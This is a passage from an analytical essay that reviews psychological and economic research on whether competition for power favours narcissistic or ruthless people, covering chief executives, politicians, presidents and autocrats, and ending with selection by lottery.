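Students who scored higher on an honesty questionnaire made fewer selfish choices at the start, but gaining power increased their selfish choices about as much as other people's. An organization that promoted only honest people would therefore start with less selfish leaders, but these results give no reason to expect those leaders to resist the effect of power. That effect was larger among leaders with higher testosterone.

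It is less clear that power changed what the leaders wanted. Bendahan and colleagues suggest that power makes it psychologically easier to break a norm. But their games also changed the consequences of a selfish choice. A leader with one follower could gain 50 points by making that person lose 60. With three followers, the same gain made each of them lose only 20, which someone with unchanged values might find easier to justify. The rise in selfish choices was also much clearer when leaders gained the option worth 150 points than when they gained more followers. A larger temptation could produce that result even if the leaders' characters stayed the same, just as a person in the earlier toy model seeks more power when each further unit becomes easier to get.

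Mead and colleagues (2018) tested more directly whether power changes people, by measuring whether gaining it raises their narcissism scores. They separated grandiosity from a second component, entitlement and exploitativeness, and expected power to raise mainly the second. That component is more relevant here because it includes the questionnaire statement about never being satisfied. *Testosterone increases narcissism and corruption among those with power, study suggests* (Dolan, 2018) reports that when people had power, those with higher testosterone felt more entitled and more willing to exploit others. This extends Bendahan's work but does not repeat the same experiment, and it suggests that power brings out such attitudes much more in some people than in others.

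If brief power in a laboratory can do this, years in office might do more. Anderson and colleagues suspect so, and suggest that when a chief executive behaves badly, the post may be the cause. Their own data only partly support this. When they measured personality again in 2018, people with more power did not describe themselves as more disagreeable than people with less, but they did behave more intimidatingly, according to both themselves and their coworkers. Perhaps office changes how people treat subordinates without changing how they see themselves, or perhaps those people were intimidating before they rose. Most of these graduates also had bosses who could still restrain them.

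## Chief executives and what they do with power

Chief executives have no boss except the board of directors. The board can fire them, but its members see them only occasionally and rely on them for much of their information about the company. If competition for posts produces maximizers, they should be easier to find among chief executives than among middle managers, and freer to act that way. So it is worth asking how unusual chief executives are and whether they use the job as a maximizer would.

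### Reading personality from photographs and pay

Chief executives rarely fill in personality questionnaires for researchers, and a narcissistic one might not answer honestly. Researchers therefore use at-a-distance measures, which estimate personality from public traces. Chatterjee and Hambrick (2007), in *It's All about Me*, pioneered this approach with 111 chief executives in the computer hardware and software industries between 1992 and 2004. Their narcissism index combined several indicators:

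- how prominent the chief executive's photograph was in the annual report, which depends on its size and on whether anyone else is in it
- how prominent they were in the company's press releases
- how much they earned compared with the company's second-highest-paid executive
- how often they said "I" or "me" in interviews

Chief executives with higher scores changed their companies' strategies more and made more and larger acquisitions. Their companies' results were more extreme and fluctuated more, but Chatterjee and Hambrick found that average performance was generally no better or worse than at other companies. These chief executives resemble the gambler in the promotion tournament, whose projects vary more than other people's without being better.

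The index could partly be measuring power, though. A chief executive who dominates the board can get a big photograph, a big salary and approval for acquisitions without being any more narcissistic than one with a stricter board. Success could have a similar effect, since a company may feature its leader more prominently after a good year. Measuring power would be a particular problem for an argument about who rises to the top, because the index would make powerful people look narcissistic whatever they are like.

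Other at-a-distance measures only partly agree with this one. In *Narcissism at the CEO–TMT Interface* (TMT stands for "top management team"), Junge, Graf-Vlachy and colleagues (2024) compared several such measures in a sample of 147 chief executives. Their own index, which uses LinkedIn profiles, correlated 0.54 with Chatterjee and Hambrick's but only 0.21 with the size of the chief executive's signature, another common indicator of narcissism. At 0.21, each measure accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other, which is very little for two measures of the same trait.

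Honsová and colleagues (2026) combined 124 studies from 2007 to 2025 and found that the results depended strongly on how researchers measured narcissism. Narcissism often had a weak or even negative link with company performance when chief executives described themselves, but the link was slightly positive when other people rated them. Measures such as the narcissism index and signature size gave inconsistent results, and may reflect something other than narcissism. In an article from the Prague University of Economics and Business, Honsová adds that researchers may simply lack a reliable measure that is easy to use on top managers, so the contradictions don't necessarily mean that narcissists help some companies and harm others.

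This weakens earlier claims that narcissistic chief executives help their companies, as well as claims that they harm them. *The Double-Edged Sword of CEO Narcissism* (Kraft, 2022) had proposed that they may benefit their companies through innovation. Junge and colleagues review one earlier study that links narcissistic chief executives to managerial fraud and another that links them to less corporate misconduct. Chatterjee and Hambrick's findings still show that chief executives who are prominent and much better paid than their colleagues buy more companies, and that their companies' results vary more, but it is less clear that narcissism is the reason.

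### How chief executives compare with other people

Researchers can also ask people who know the chief executive well. Tayan's *Are Narcissistic CEOs All That Bad?* describes a 2020 survey in which 182 directors rated 179 chief executives. On a short narcissism questionnaire scored from 1 to 7, the typical chief executive got 2.1. About 18% scored above 4, and 2% scored above 6. The typical scores for agreeableness and humility were 5.5 and 6 on similar scales.

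Tayan compares the 18% with an expert estimate that 5% of Americans are narcissistic, and concludes that narcissism may be up to three times as common among chief executives. The comparison is shaky, because the 5% doesn't come from directors using the same questionnaire and cutoff. Directors may also underrate narcissism because they think well of someone they helped to appoint, or because, as Tayan notes, some narcissists are good at feigning humility. Still, the typical score was low and a minority were high, as we would expect if narcissism helps people rise only a little.

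The survey also casts doubt on Chatterjee and Hambrick's use of relative pay as an indicator of narcissism. The chief executives whom directors rated more narcissistic earned 2.1 times as much as their company's second-highest-paid executive, while those rated less narcissistic earned 2.3 times as much. If the ratings are right, a large pay gap was not a sign of narcissism in this sample.

*Are CEOs Different?* (Kaplan and Sorensen, 2021) compares candidates for chief executive with candidates for other senior posts. Its data are 2,603 assessments by ghSMART, a consulting firm that companies and investors pay to assess executives. In a four-hour interview, an assessor went through each candidate's life from childhood onwards and asked for specific examples of their behaviour. The assessor then graded the candidate on about 30 characteristics. The firm's fee didn't depend on whether the candidate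 got the job.

Kaplan and Sorensen found that four factors explained about half of the variation in the grades. One is general ability, and the other three are scales with different strengths at each end. The execution scale, for example, runs from being aggressive, fast and proactive to treating others with respect, listening well and accepting criticism. The table shows averages from their 2017 working paper, roughly in standard deviations, with 0 as the average for all candidates. Positive numbers mean more of the quality named first.

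| Factor | Candidates for chief executive | Candidates who got that job | Candidates for chief financial officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | 0.14 | 0.19 | −0.32 |
| Execution over interpersonal skills | 0.13 | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| Charisma over analysis | 0.21 | 0.29 | −0.49 |
| Strategy over detail | 0.19 | 0.19 | −0.17 |

Candidates for chief executive differ from finance candidates in every row, but they differ little from the average candidate. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random candidate for chief executive would score higher than a random candidate from the whole sample on any one factor about 54% to 56% of the time.

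They also differed little from the average candidate on the characteristics closest to callousness. On a scale from 1 to 4, they averaged 3.54 for treating people with respect, compared with 3.56 for all candidates, and 3.86 for integrity, compared with 3.88. They scored somewhat higher on aggressiveness (3.62 compared with 3.52).

Everyone in the sample was already a candidate for a senior job, so the comparison wouldn't show whether earlier promotions had favoured callous people. A British study by Palaiou and Furnham, which Kaplan and Sorensen cite, partly addresses this by comparing 138 chief executives with almost 8,000 other employees. The chief executives described themselves as more extraverted, more conscientious and less neurotic, which fits the Swedish military records. They also described themselves as more agreeable.

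Only 36 of the 817 candidates for chief executive in the ghSMART data were at publicly traded companies. Most of the rest were at companies backed by private equity or venture capital, so we learn less about people who run very large corporations.

### What boards choose at the last step

Companies seem to favour different people when they choose a chief executive than in the steps leading up to that choice. About 10% of the candidates for other posts later became chief executives somewhere, and those who leaned towards execution were more likely to. But among candidates for chief executive, companies tended to pick those with better interpersonal skills. A candidate who leaned one standard deviation further from execution towards interpersonal skills was about 18% more likely to get the job, and one with general ability one standard deviation higher was about 25% more likely. On average,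 the successful candidates leaned towards execution only about a third as much as all candidates for the job.

Kaplan and Sorensen suggest that boards give too much weight to interpersonal skills, since their earlier research found that ability and execution skills predicted success as a chief executive. This preference could help or hurt power-seekers. It puts openly aggressive candidates at a slight disadvantage in the last round, but it also rewards anyone who can appear respectful and attentive. Two senior ghSMART executives have since written a book that draws on this result and advises executives to work hard to seem likeable in interviews, which a patient manipulator could do as well as anyone.

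The traits companies look for in chief executives also change. *Have CEOs Changed?* (Decressin, Kaplan and Sorensen, 2024) extended the data to 4,939 candidates and found that chief executives hired from 2009 onwards, after the financial crisis, were less charismatic and more detail-oriented than those hired before it. An advantage that depends on charisma may therefore be smaller in some decades than in others.

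### Whom narcissistic chief executives appoint

Chief executives also influence who gets the jobs just below them. If narcissistic chief executives prefer people like themselves, just one could make narcissists more likely to be promoted throughout the company.

Junge and colleagues, at TU Dortmund and FAU Erlangen-Nuremberg, tested this on 4,396 appointments to top management teams between 2015 and 2019, all at companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American shares. The LinkedIn index counts the pictures of the executive, words of self-description, past jobs, skills and credentials on each profile. Executives without a profile get the lowest possible score.

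When a chief executive scored one standard deviation higher on this index, the executives who joined their team scored 0.18 standard deviations higher on average. An influence of that size would fade quickly. If one of those executives later became chief executive and chose executives in the same way, their own appointees would score only about 0.03 standard deviations above average (0.18 × 0.18).

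The correlation may also arise because some companies encourage everyone to keep a detailed profile, or attract people who change jobs often. Junge and colleagues tried to rule out such causes by using the average score of the other chief executives in the same industry as an instrument, which is a variable that should be related to a chief executive's narcissism but have no separate effect on whom the company appoints. However, their model also holds industry constant. Within an industry, the average of the others is low when the remaining person's score is high, so the instrument seems to add almost no information beyond the score it was meant to replace. It is safer to treat the 0.18 as a correlation.

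Decressin and colleagues tested whether chief executives resembled the other top executives whom ghSMART assessed for the same company. They found a clear match in general ability, but no consistent pattern for the other three factors. None of those factors measures narcissism, so this doesn't contradict the LinkedIn result. It does suggest that chief executives don't surround themselves with people who resemble them in every respect.

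The LinkedIn data also fit poorly with the idea that each promotion selects for narcissism. Chief executives averaged −0.26 on the index, compared with −0.04 for the rest of their teams and 0.22 for newly appointed executives. Either chief executives are no more narcissistic than the people just below them, or the index partly measures how much someone needs a good LinkedIn profile. People who have just changed jobs probably need a good profile more than someone who already runs the company.

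Chief executives who were one standard deviation more narcissistic also had about 8% more departures from their teams, or roughly one extra departure every 17 years at the average rate. The people who left were not clearly more or less narcissistic than those who stayed, so departures don't seem to make the team more narcissistic.

### How narcissistic leaders treat people

Narcissism seems to predict how leaders behave better than it predicts who becomes a leader. *Narcissism and Destructive Leadership* (2025), a meta-analysis from Virginia Tech, covers leaders in general, not just chief executives. Across 24 samples with 5,498 people, it found a correlation of 0.44 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.58) between a leader's narcissism and destructive leadership, which is behaviour that harms subordinates or the organization, such as abusive supervision. The correlation between narcissism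 and emerging as a leader was only 0.16.

Even weak selection could therefore do some harm. If the trait in the earlier 1-in-1,000 contest is narcissism, the winners average 0.54 standard deviations above other people in narcissism and should be about 0.24 standard deviations above average in destructive leadership (0.54 × 0.44).

Part of the 0.44 correlation between leaders' narcissism and destructive leadership comes from how people fill in surveys. The correlation was stronger when the same followers rated both their leader's narcissism and destructive behaviour, probably because people who dislike their boss rate them badly on everything. Followers' own narcissism also had a small correlation with destructive leadership (0.13). Narcissistic followers may provoke worse treatment or be quicker to see ordinary treatment as abuse.

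Abusing subordinates is also a poor way to maximize power. In Anderson's study of graduates, power was more strongly linked to alliances and generosity than to intimidation. But a narcissist may still lash out at a useful subordinate over a slight.

### Admiration, pay, control and the company's goals

A chief executive could in principle maximize any of several things, such as admiration, pay, control over the company or the company's success. These aims often require different decisions, so an executive's decisions can help us infer which aim they are pursuing.

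Someone who wanted control above all should become more cautious after becoming chief executive, because there is no higher job to compete for and a disastrous acquisition could get them fired. The high scorers in Chatterjee and Hambrick's study instead favoured bold actions that attract attention, which led to big losses as well as big wins. That looks more like a desire for admiration than for secure control, although overconfidence or a pay package that rewards success more than it punishes failure could have the same effect.

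Appointing other narcissists doesn't fit a desire for control either. Junge and colleagues expect narcissistic executives to challenge the chief executive's authority, so a chief executive who only wanted to keep power would do better to appoint modest, loyal deputies.

Tayan also looked at company rules that help leaders keep their positions. One is a staggered board, where only some directors face election each year, so outsiders take longer to replace the board. The more narcissistic chief executives were less likely to have this protection, but slightly more likely to run companies where some shares carry extra votes, which can help insiders keep control. Tayan suggests that narcissists may have enough informal influence over their boards to do without formal protection. The evidence on control is therefore ambiguous.

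The more narcissistic chief executives in that survey had median pay of $10.34 million, about a third more than the others. But the second-highest-paid executives at their companies also earned more. This could be because larger companies pay all their top executives more or, as Tayan suggests, because the chief executive is buying a deputy's loyalty. High pay alone doesn't show that someone puts money before everything else.

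Narcissists show little sign of pursuing the company's success more single-mindedly than other people do. In Tayan's survey, the median annual share return was 4% under the more narcissistic chief executives and 27% under the others. This doesn't prove that narcissism hurts returns, since directors may rate a chief executive as more narcissistic when the share price is falling. Chatterjee and Hambrick found no average difference in performance, and Honsová and colleagues found no clear answer in the studies they combined.

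A desire for admiration best fits the evidence on narcissistic chief executives. *CEO Characteristics and Corporate Social Responsibility and Irresponsibility* (Ozgen, Sim and colleagues, 2026) combined 420 studies of chief executives and their companies' conduct, and found that companies with narcissistic chief executives tended to show both more social responsibility and more irresponsibility. Someone who wants applause might spend money on visible good works while neglecting harm that few people notice. Tayan's survey also found higher environmental, social and governance ratings under narcissists, and suggests that some of them may want good publicity. If so, their need for approval would restrain them mainly when others are watching.

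The desire to look superior can interfere with any goal that requires good advice. An article in INSEAD Knowledge describes a study of 300 large American companies between 1997 and 2006. Directors often sit on more than one board, so they can report how a strategy worked elsewhere. Narcissistic chief executives relied less on other directors' experience and more on their own, and highly narcissistic ones may have done the opposite of what other directors had seen, to show their superiority. A maximizer would use good information regardless of who provided it. However, the study used an index like Chatterjee and Hambrick's, so its findings may partly reflect chief executives' power to ignore their boards.

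Narcissists can also obstruct one another. Junge and colleagues found that companies with more narcissistic chief executives had more extreme results when the rest of the team was low in narcissism, but less extreme results when the team was highly narcissistic. They suggest that narcissistic executives push their own strategies instead of following the chief executive's, leaving the company without a coherent plan. They didn't observe these disputes directly, but if they are right, a team of people who each want to dominate is less able to pursue one goal than a team with only one such person.

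Of the three conditions for a maximizer, narcissistic chief executives come closest to meeting the one about norms, because narcissistic leaders tend to treat people badly. They are further from putting one goal above all others, since pursuing admiration seems to deprive them of useful advice and perhaps job security. We have almost no evidence on whether they are ever satisfied. Frequent acquisitions might suggest that someone never has enough, but none of these studies tested whether chief executives would turn down more power if it required a personal sacrifice.

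An executive who resembles a maximizer more closely may not be narcissistic. People with strong execution skills are fast, persistent and efficient, and they hold others to account. They could pursue a company's goals relentlessly without much desire for personal power. But companies usually ask for less than maximization. According to Decressin and colleagues, ghSMART's reports typically list five to ten objectives for the job in order of importance, and a common one is to raise revenue from one level to another within a set number of years. Whether an executive keeps pushing for growth after meeting that objective may depend less on their personality than on whether the board sets a higher target.

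## Politicians, presidents and autocrats

Unlike chief executives, heads of government mostly set their own targets, and autocrats can often decide how long to stay in office, so politics gives a maximizer the most freedom. Researchers can also study wanting office, running for it and winning it as separate stages of a political career.

### Who wants to run

Political scientists call an early interest in running for office "nascent ambition". They usually measure it by asking people whether they have ever thought about running and how qualified they feel. Blais and Pruysers (2017), in *The Power of the Dark Side*, compared the answers with Dark Triad scores. According to Peterson and Palmer (2021), in *The Dark is Rising*, the study linked two of the traits, narcissism and Machiavellianism, to feeling qualified for a political career and likely to succeed in one.

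In their earlier survey, *The Dark Triad and nascent political ambition* (2019), Peterson and Palmer also asked about the work of campaigning. Narcissism was most consistently linked with wanting to run, while Machiavellians were also interested in what a candidate has to do. That is a little more worrying than the result from Singapore, where Machiavellianism hardly predicted students' plans to lead once the researchers held other traits constant. Politics may appeal to calculating people more than management does.

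The 2021 study surveyed 804 Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. People at the very top of the combined Dark Triad scale were about 60 percentage points more likely than people at the very bottom to say they had thought many times about running for office. Kindly traits, such as faith in humanity, were not clearly linked to that answer, although people with more faith in humanity felt more qualified.

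An effect that large is suspicious. The three dark traits correlated between 0.81 and 0.89 in this sample, whereas the study cited at the start found correlations between 0.20 and 0.50. Agreeing with any statement in the questionnaire raises a dark trait score, so people who tend to agree with whatever a survey asks will score high on all three. The same habit would make them report more of everything else, and Machiavellians in this sample did report more charitable activity. The figure of 60 points is probably much too high, although Peterson and Palmer point to earlier research in which such samples reproduced standard findings.

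### Who gets onto the ballot

*Too honest and humble to run for office?* (van de Wardt, Bundi and colleagues, 2025) followed the process further in a larger survey of 11,610 people in Canada, Denmark, Israel, the Netherlands and Switzerland. It measured honesty-humility, a trait that combines sincerity, fairness, modesty and a lack of greed. Low honesty-humility overlaps heavily with what the three dark traits have in common. The table shows the chances that the study's statistical model predicts for people at the two ends of the scale.

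| Outcome | Lowest possible honesty-humility | Highest possible honesty-humility |
|---|---|---|
| Had thought about running | 38% | 13% |
| Felt at least somewhat qualified | 65% | 29% |
| Had been asked to run | 14% | 6% |
| Had run for office | 21% | 2% |

Few people score near either end of the honesty-humility scale. Going from the 25th to the 75th percentile lowered the chance of having run for office by only 3 percentage points, and the chance of having been asked to run by 2. But running for office is rare, so even 3 points is a sizeable difference.

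The row about being asked is relevant to the promotion filter. Parties have good reasons to avoid dishonest candidates, but they don't seem to screen them out at this stage. Van de Wardt and colleagues note that people low in honesty-humility may promote themselves more and be quicker to accept an invitation, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that recruiters like dishonesty.

More extraverted people felt more qualified for office but were slightly less likely to have run, which doesn't fit the rest of the evidence on leaders. The researchers suggest that most of these candidacies were for local posts, where being outgoing matters less. Careless answers could also contribute. About one respondent in 15 said they had run for office. Someone who clicks at random will average 4 on a seven-point scale, below the sample's averages of about 5 for both honesty-humility and extraversion, and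 will often claim to have run. If 2% of respondents answered at random, they would make up more than a tenth of the supposed candidates and make candidates look less honest and less outgoing than they are. Careless answers probably can't explain the whole result for honesty-humility, which appeared in all five countries and also for outcomes that many respondents reported, such as feeling qualified.

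*Do we only have narcissists to choose from?* (Sendinc and Hatemi, 2023), a nationally representative American study, also found that people who had run for office were more narcissistic than others. It measured narcissism with a single question asking people whether they are narcissists. Other American research cited by van de Wardt and colleagues found that empathetic people are also more likely to run, so politics seems to attract more than one kind of person.

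Schumacher and Zettler found the opposite for higher office in Denmark, where candidates for the national parliament described themselves as more honest and humble than the general population. The candidates may have been flattering themselves, since politicians have more reason than anonymous citizens to give respectable answers. Alternatively, van de Wardt and colleagues suggest that dishonest people are common in local politics but less likely to advance to parliament. If so, later rounds of selection would partly undo the first, contrary to the assumption in the earlier arithmetic that every round favors the same traits.

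### Who wins

Economists have reasons to expect politics to attract the less able. Capable people can earn more elsewhere, so they give up more by entering politics, and everyone benefits from good government whether or not they help to run it. In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) tested this with records on the whole Swedish population, including every municipal politician and member of parliament.

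Dal Bó and colleagues found that politicians were on average smarter and better leaders than the people they represented. They measured ability using the army's tests of young men, which also supplied the data on Swedish chief executives. The advantage remained when they took family background into account, and politicians' parents were spread remarkably evenly across incomes and social classes. Politicians from poorer families were especially strongly selected for ability, perhaps because they had fewer other advantages to rely on.

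These results show that a democracy can fill its offices with capable people. Like the results for chief executives, they do not show whether those people are moderate in their desire for power, which matters because ability makes a power-hungry politician more dangerous.

Surveys cited by van de Wardt and colleagues found that people prefer politicians who are more honest and humble than themselves, and like candidates less the darker their personalities seem. But voters have to judge character from a campaign, and they favour dominant candidates more in uncertain times.

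*The Electoral Success of Angels and Demons* (Nai, 2019) used expert ratings of 122 candidates in 55 national elections worldwide to test whether dark traits win votes. That is a large sample for a study of national leaders, but it is too small to detect weak effects reliably. If a trait had a correlation of 0.16 with electoral success, a simple test on 122 candidates would detect it only about four times in ten.

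The ratings may also be biased. VU Amsterdam quotes Nai as saying that dark traits are particularly frequent in authoritarian leaders and populists. Many academics dislike such leaders and may rate them as darker for that reason. Asking more experts reduces random error, but it doesn't remove a prejudice that most of them share. A better check is to compare how left-wing and right-wing experts rate the same candidates. If both sides rank the candidates in the same order but disagree about how dark they are overall, studies that compare candidates can still be informative. Knowing the election result may also distort the ratings, because experts can see the same stubbornness as resolve in a winner and arrogance in a loser.

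PsyPost's *Surprising link found between dark traits in politicians and positive campaigning* describes a study that instead surveyed the candidates themselves, 2,133 people who ran for German state parliaments between 2021 and 2023. The questionnaire covered narcissism, Machiavellianism, psychopathy and spitefulness, though candidates may hide their faults. The study linked dark traits to campaigns that praise the candidate's own plans and achievements, and self-promotion comes naturally to narcissists. A candidate with dark traits can therefore run a positive campaign, which makes it harder for voters to act on their preference for honesty.

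### Forty-two presidents

In a project led by Steven Rubenzer and Thomas Faschingbauer, 121 biographers and other experts filled in a long personality questionnaire about one or more American presidents, with an average of about four raters per president. They described each man as he was in the five years before he took office. This should exclude any effect of the presidency on his personality, though the experts knew what each president went on to do.

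Two studies used these ratings for the 42 presidents up to George W. Bush. Watts, Smith and colleagues (2013) studied narcissism in *The Double-Edged Sword of Grandiose Narcissism*, and Lilienfeld, Waldman and colleagues (2012) studied psychopathy in *Fearless Dominance and the U.S. Presidency*. Both calculated trait scores from the Big Five answers and compared the presidents with the questionnaire's published norms.

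| Trait | Presidents' average, in standard deviations above the norm |
|---|---|
| Grandiose narcissism (flamboyant, domineering) | 0.78 |
| Vulnerable narcissism (fragile, withdrawn) | 0.01 |
| Fearless dominance (bold, charming, hard to frighten) | 0.42 |
| Impulsive antisociality (reckless, rebellious, blames others) | 0.06 |
| Core psychopathic traits (guiltless, self-important, glib) | 0.74 |
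| Antisocial lifestyle | 0.13 |

With 42 presidents, chance alone could move each figure by about 0.3 in either direction. The comparison group is also a problem, because the questionnaire's observer form is meant for friends, relatives and acquaintances, who may rate someone more kindly than a biographer with access to that person's letters.

Lilienfeld and colleagues read their results as fairly reassuring, because presidents were high on the more useful parts of psychopathy and ordinary on the harmful parts. The results for core psychopathic traits fit that reading badly, because by this measure presidents were more callous than other people, as well as bolder. These traits mostly reflect low agreeableness, and they barely correlated with fearless dominance (0.16). However, the experts agreed less about these traits than about narcissism, with an average correlation between raters of 0.31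 compared with 0.68.

The figure for grandiose narcissism is consistent with weak selection. If the presidency were a single contest that one person in a million won, the selection intensity would be about 4.95, and a correlation of about 0.16 between narcissism and winning would produce a shift of 0.78. That happens to match the correlation from the group experiments. But presidents usually win many contests before the last one. Over eight rounds like those in the earlier example, a correlation of 0.08 would produce the same shift.

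Individual scores also show that the presidency has had several times its share of very narcissistic holders, though most presidents have not been very narcissistic. About eight of the 42 presidents, including Monroe, Grant and Coolidge, were less narcissistic than the norm. Lyndon Johnson, Theodore Roosevelt and Andrew Jackson were more than two standard deviations above the norm, based on the spread among presidents. We would expect one person that extreme in a random group of 42.

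Watts and colleagues also compared presidents' narcissism with their performance. Historians rated the more narcissistic presidents as more persuasive and better in a crisis, and these presidents won the popular vote more often and initiated more legislation. They also behaved less ethically and faced more attempts at impeachment. The benefits mostly disappeared when the researchers controlled for extraversion, and the harms disappeared when they controlled for agreeableness. Some of these results are fragile. The strongest, for example, concerns impeachment proceedings, which very few presidents have faced.

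Narcissism had no link with presidents' re-election, and among presidents who served one term or less, the more narcissistic were more likely to have run again and lost. Experts rated more narcissistic presidents as more oriented towards power, but narcissism accounted for only about 6% of the variation in those ratings. It accounted for less than 2% of the variation in how far presidents put political success above good policy, and that link could be due to chance.

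The psychologist David Winter tried to measure the desire for power directly by counting images of power in inaugural addresses. This comes closer to the trait the four-step reply needs. But presidents don't write their speeches alone, and ordinary people don't give inaugural addresses that could serve as a comparison. We can use Winter's scores to rank presidents against one another, but not to determine whether presidents want power more than other people do.

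### Hayek on why dictatorships promote the ruthless

Every president in these studies had to win over voters who could also remove him. Hayek's *Why the Worst Get on Top* gives reasons to expect stronger selection where nobody can remove the leader. Hayek argued that a would-be dictator needs a large group whose members agree on nearly everything, and that educated people differ too much in their views to form one. The leader then adds gullible people with no firm convictions, who will accept any creed they hear often enough. The leader holds the group together by giving it an enemy, because people agree more easily on whom to hate than on what to build.

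Hayek also argues that a state that puts one goal above everything will at some point need officials to lie, spy and hurt others for it. Officials with scruples refuse or do the work badly, so the unscrupulous get promoted. He cites the economist Frank Knight, who thought the people in charge of such a state were about as likely to dislike power as a tender-hearted person was to become the whipping-master on a slave plantation.

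Ruthlessness has become a requirement of the job, so its correlation with promotion in the earlier formula could be far above 0.16. With a correlation of 0.5, one round that kept the top quarter would raise average ruthlessness by 0.64 standard deviations instead of 0.20. That is a much faster increase than any in the evidence on companies or presidents.

This process selects for willingness to do terrible things on command. A secret policeman may have no scruples but want nothing more than a pension. Hayek's argument therefore supports the condition about norms in the test for a maximizer, but provides much less evidence about the conditions on satisfaction and single-mindedness. The argument also has exceptions. Mikhail Gorbachev rose through every level of the Soviet Communist Party, then loosened its control over the country and resigned in 1991 when the state dissolved.

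### Why rulers prefer loyal mediocrities

*Dictators and Their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) models a different kind of selection, in which a dictator chooses a deputy, or vizier, to deal with plots. A competent vizier can tell a serious plot from a hopeless one. That skill protects the dictator, but it also helps the vizier judge when he would gain by changing sides. A less competent vizier can't judge which plots will succeed, so betrayal is riskier for him. Weak dictators, who have the most to fear from treason, therefore choose loyal but mediocre deputies.

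This needn't contradict Hayek, since a deputy can be both mediocre and cruel. A ruler may even prefer deputies who have committed crimes for the regime, because they would have the most to lose if it fell. But the model goes against the idea that dictatorships promote the most capable power-seekers to the top, because it implies that a dictator should keep able, ambitious and patient people out of the inner circle.

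Such a person can counter this by looking dull. Stalin's rivals in the 1920s underestimated him as a plodding administrator. When Nasser died in 1970, powerful Egyptians accepted Anwar Sadat as president partly because they thought he would be easy to control, and within a year he had arrested them. A filter against visible ambition may thus favor people who can hide their ambition. The model also explains little about rulers who took power through a revolution or a coup, because no dictator chose them.

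### Malevolent rulers

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) is about people who could get through all these filters. Althaus and Baumann call people malevolent if they score high on the Dark Triad and on sadism, the enjoyment of others' suffering. Most such people do limited damage, because they are impulsive and make enemies or end up in prison. The dangerous ones combine cruelty with ambition and enough self-control to plan for years and hide what they are like. Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao.

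The combination of ambition, strategic skill and cruelty is rare, but a large country will always have some people with all three. If the traits are unrelated and a person has to be more than two standard deviations above average on each, about one person in 85,000 would qualify, or about 600 in a country with 50 million adults. How often one of them ends up in charge depends on how the country selects its leaders.

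Notorious examples can't show how strongly autocracy selects for malevolent people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 500 autocrats are malevolent, and that 10% of the malevolent ones and 1% of the rest commit mass murder. We would then expect about ten mass murderers, half of them malevolent. A historian who studied only those ten might conclude that autocracy strongly selects for malevolence, though only one in ten of all the autocrats is malevolent. The historian would also miss the roughly 45 malevolent autocrats who did not commit mass murder.

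Explaining atrocities by a ruler's personality can also be circular. Nobody gave Stalin a personality test before he took power, and biographers who call him sadistic rely largely on what he did as ruler. If we infer his malevolence from his atrocities, we can't then use it to explain them. Ideology, war and the absence of any opposition also contributed to them, and a less cruel person in the same position might have ordered some of them.

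Althaus and Baumann's practical concern still holds despite much of this. The regimes of Hitler, Stalin and Mao caused tens of millions of deaths, so keeping even one such ruler from power would be very valuable, even if such rulers are atypical. But a claim about the worst rulers is weaker than the four-step reply's claim about what competition for power usually produces.

### Which rulers kept wanting more

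Hitler comes closest to being insatiable. In September 1938 he called the Sudetenland, a border region of Czechoslovakia, his last territorial demand in Europe. Within three years he had occupied the rest of the Czech lands and invaded Poland, France and the Soviet Union. Each success led to a larger aim, as it had for Napoleon. Hitler also recognized hardly any moral limits. But he did not sacrifice every other goal to power. He kept devoting trains, soldiers and officials to murdering Jews while he was losing the war, and in March 1945 he ordered the destruction of Germany's own infrastructure. If he was maximizing anything, it was something closer to a racial vision, with power as a means.

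Stalin is a better candidate for someone who put personal power first. In 1937 and 1938 he purged much of the Red Army's senior command, which made him safer from a coup but left the country weaker against Germany. Abroad he was more careful. He took territory when he thought the risk was low, but withdrew his troops from northern Iran in 1946 under pressure and ended the blockade of Berlin in 1949. This record is equally compatible with a patient pursuit of unlimited power and with a desire for security and a ring of obedient neighbours. We can't tell from his conduct which he wanted, because he was never in a position where he could gain more power at little risk and didn't need it for security.

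Francisco Franco looks more like the person in the toy model who stops when the drawbacks of further power equal the gain. In 1940 he was interested in joining the war on Germany's side, and his demands in return included French territory in Africa. Hitler wouldn't agree to his terms, and Franco stayed out. He then ruled Spain until his death in 1975 without any serious attempt at conquest. He fails the condition about norms because he was ruthless towards his opponents, but he gave up his ambitions abroad when the drawbacks were too great.

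Most modern autocrats resemble Franco more than Hitler in this respect. They hold on to office, enrich their families and crush rivals, but few try to conquer their neighbours. Their refusal to leave office is weaker evidence of an insatiable appetite for power than it seems, because a dictator who steps down may face prison, exile or death. One whose appetite was satisfied long ago could still stay on out of fear. To distinguish fear from appetite, one would need to see what autocrats do when they can retire safely.

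## Selection rules that weaken the advantage of power-seekers

A country that lets former rulers retire safely gives current rulers one less reason to cling to office. Institutions can also affect who gains power in the first place by changing who competes for it, how selective the contest is, and how much an appetite for power helps someone win.

### Choosing leaders partly by lot

A lottery makes a contest less selective without adding any winners. Classical Athens chose magistrates by lot, and Venice alternated draws and votes to choose its doge, the head of state. In 1718 the University of Basel, where powerful families had been interfering in appointments, adopted a simpler mix of the two. If more than three candidates were eligible for a chair, the professors split by lot into three groups. Each group nominated one candidate by secret vote, and a final draw decided among the three.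 A family that controlled one group could guarantee its candidate only a one-in-three chance of getting the chair.

Suppose each of the eight promotion rounds in the earlier example shortlisted the top half of the contestants and then drew half of the shortlist by lot. A quarter would still advance each time, but the selection intensity would fall from 1.27 to 0.80. After eight rounds, the survivors' average appetite for power would be about 1.0 standard deviations above the original average, instead of 1.5. But the draw also ignores ability, so the organization would lose about a third of the gain in competence it gets from promoting people.

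Berger, Osterloh and colleagues (2020), in *How to prevent leadership hubris?*, argue that a lottery also changes how leaders behave. Winning a competition may convince leaders that they are exceptional and entitled to more than other people, but they have less reason to think so if they know that luck played a part in their selection.

To test this, the researchers put 864 students in Zurich into groups of six and gave everyone a 30-question general-knowledge quiz. In 48 groups, the top scorer became leader. In another 48, a lottery picked the leader from all six members, and in the last 48, it picked from the top three scorers.

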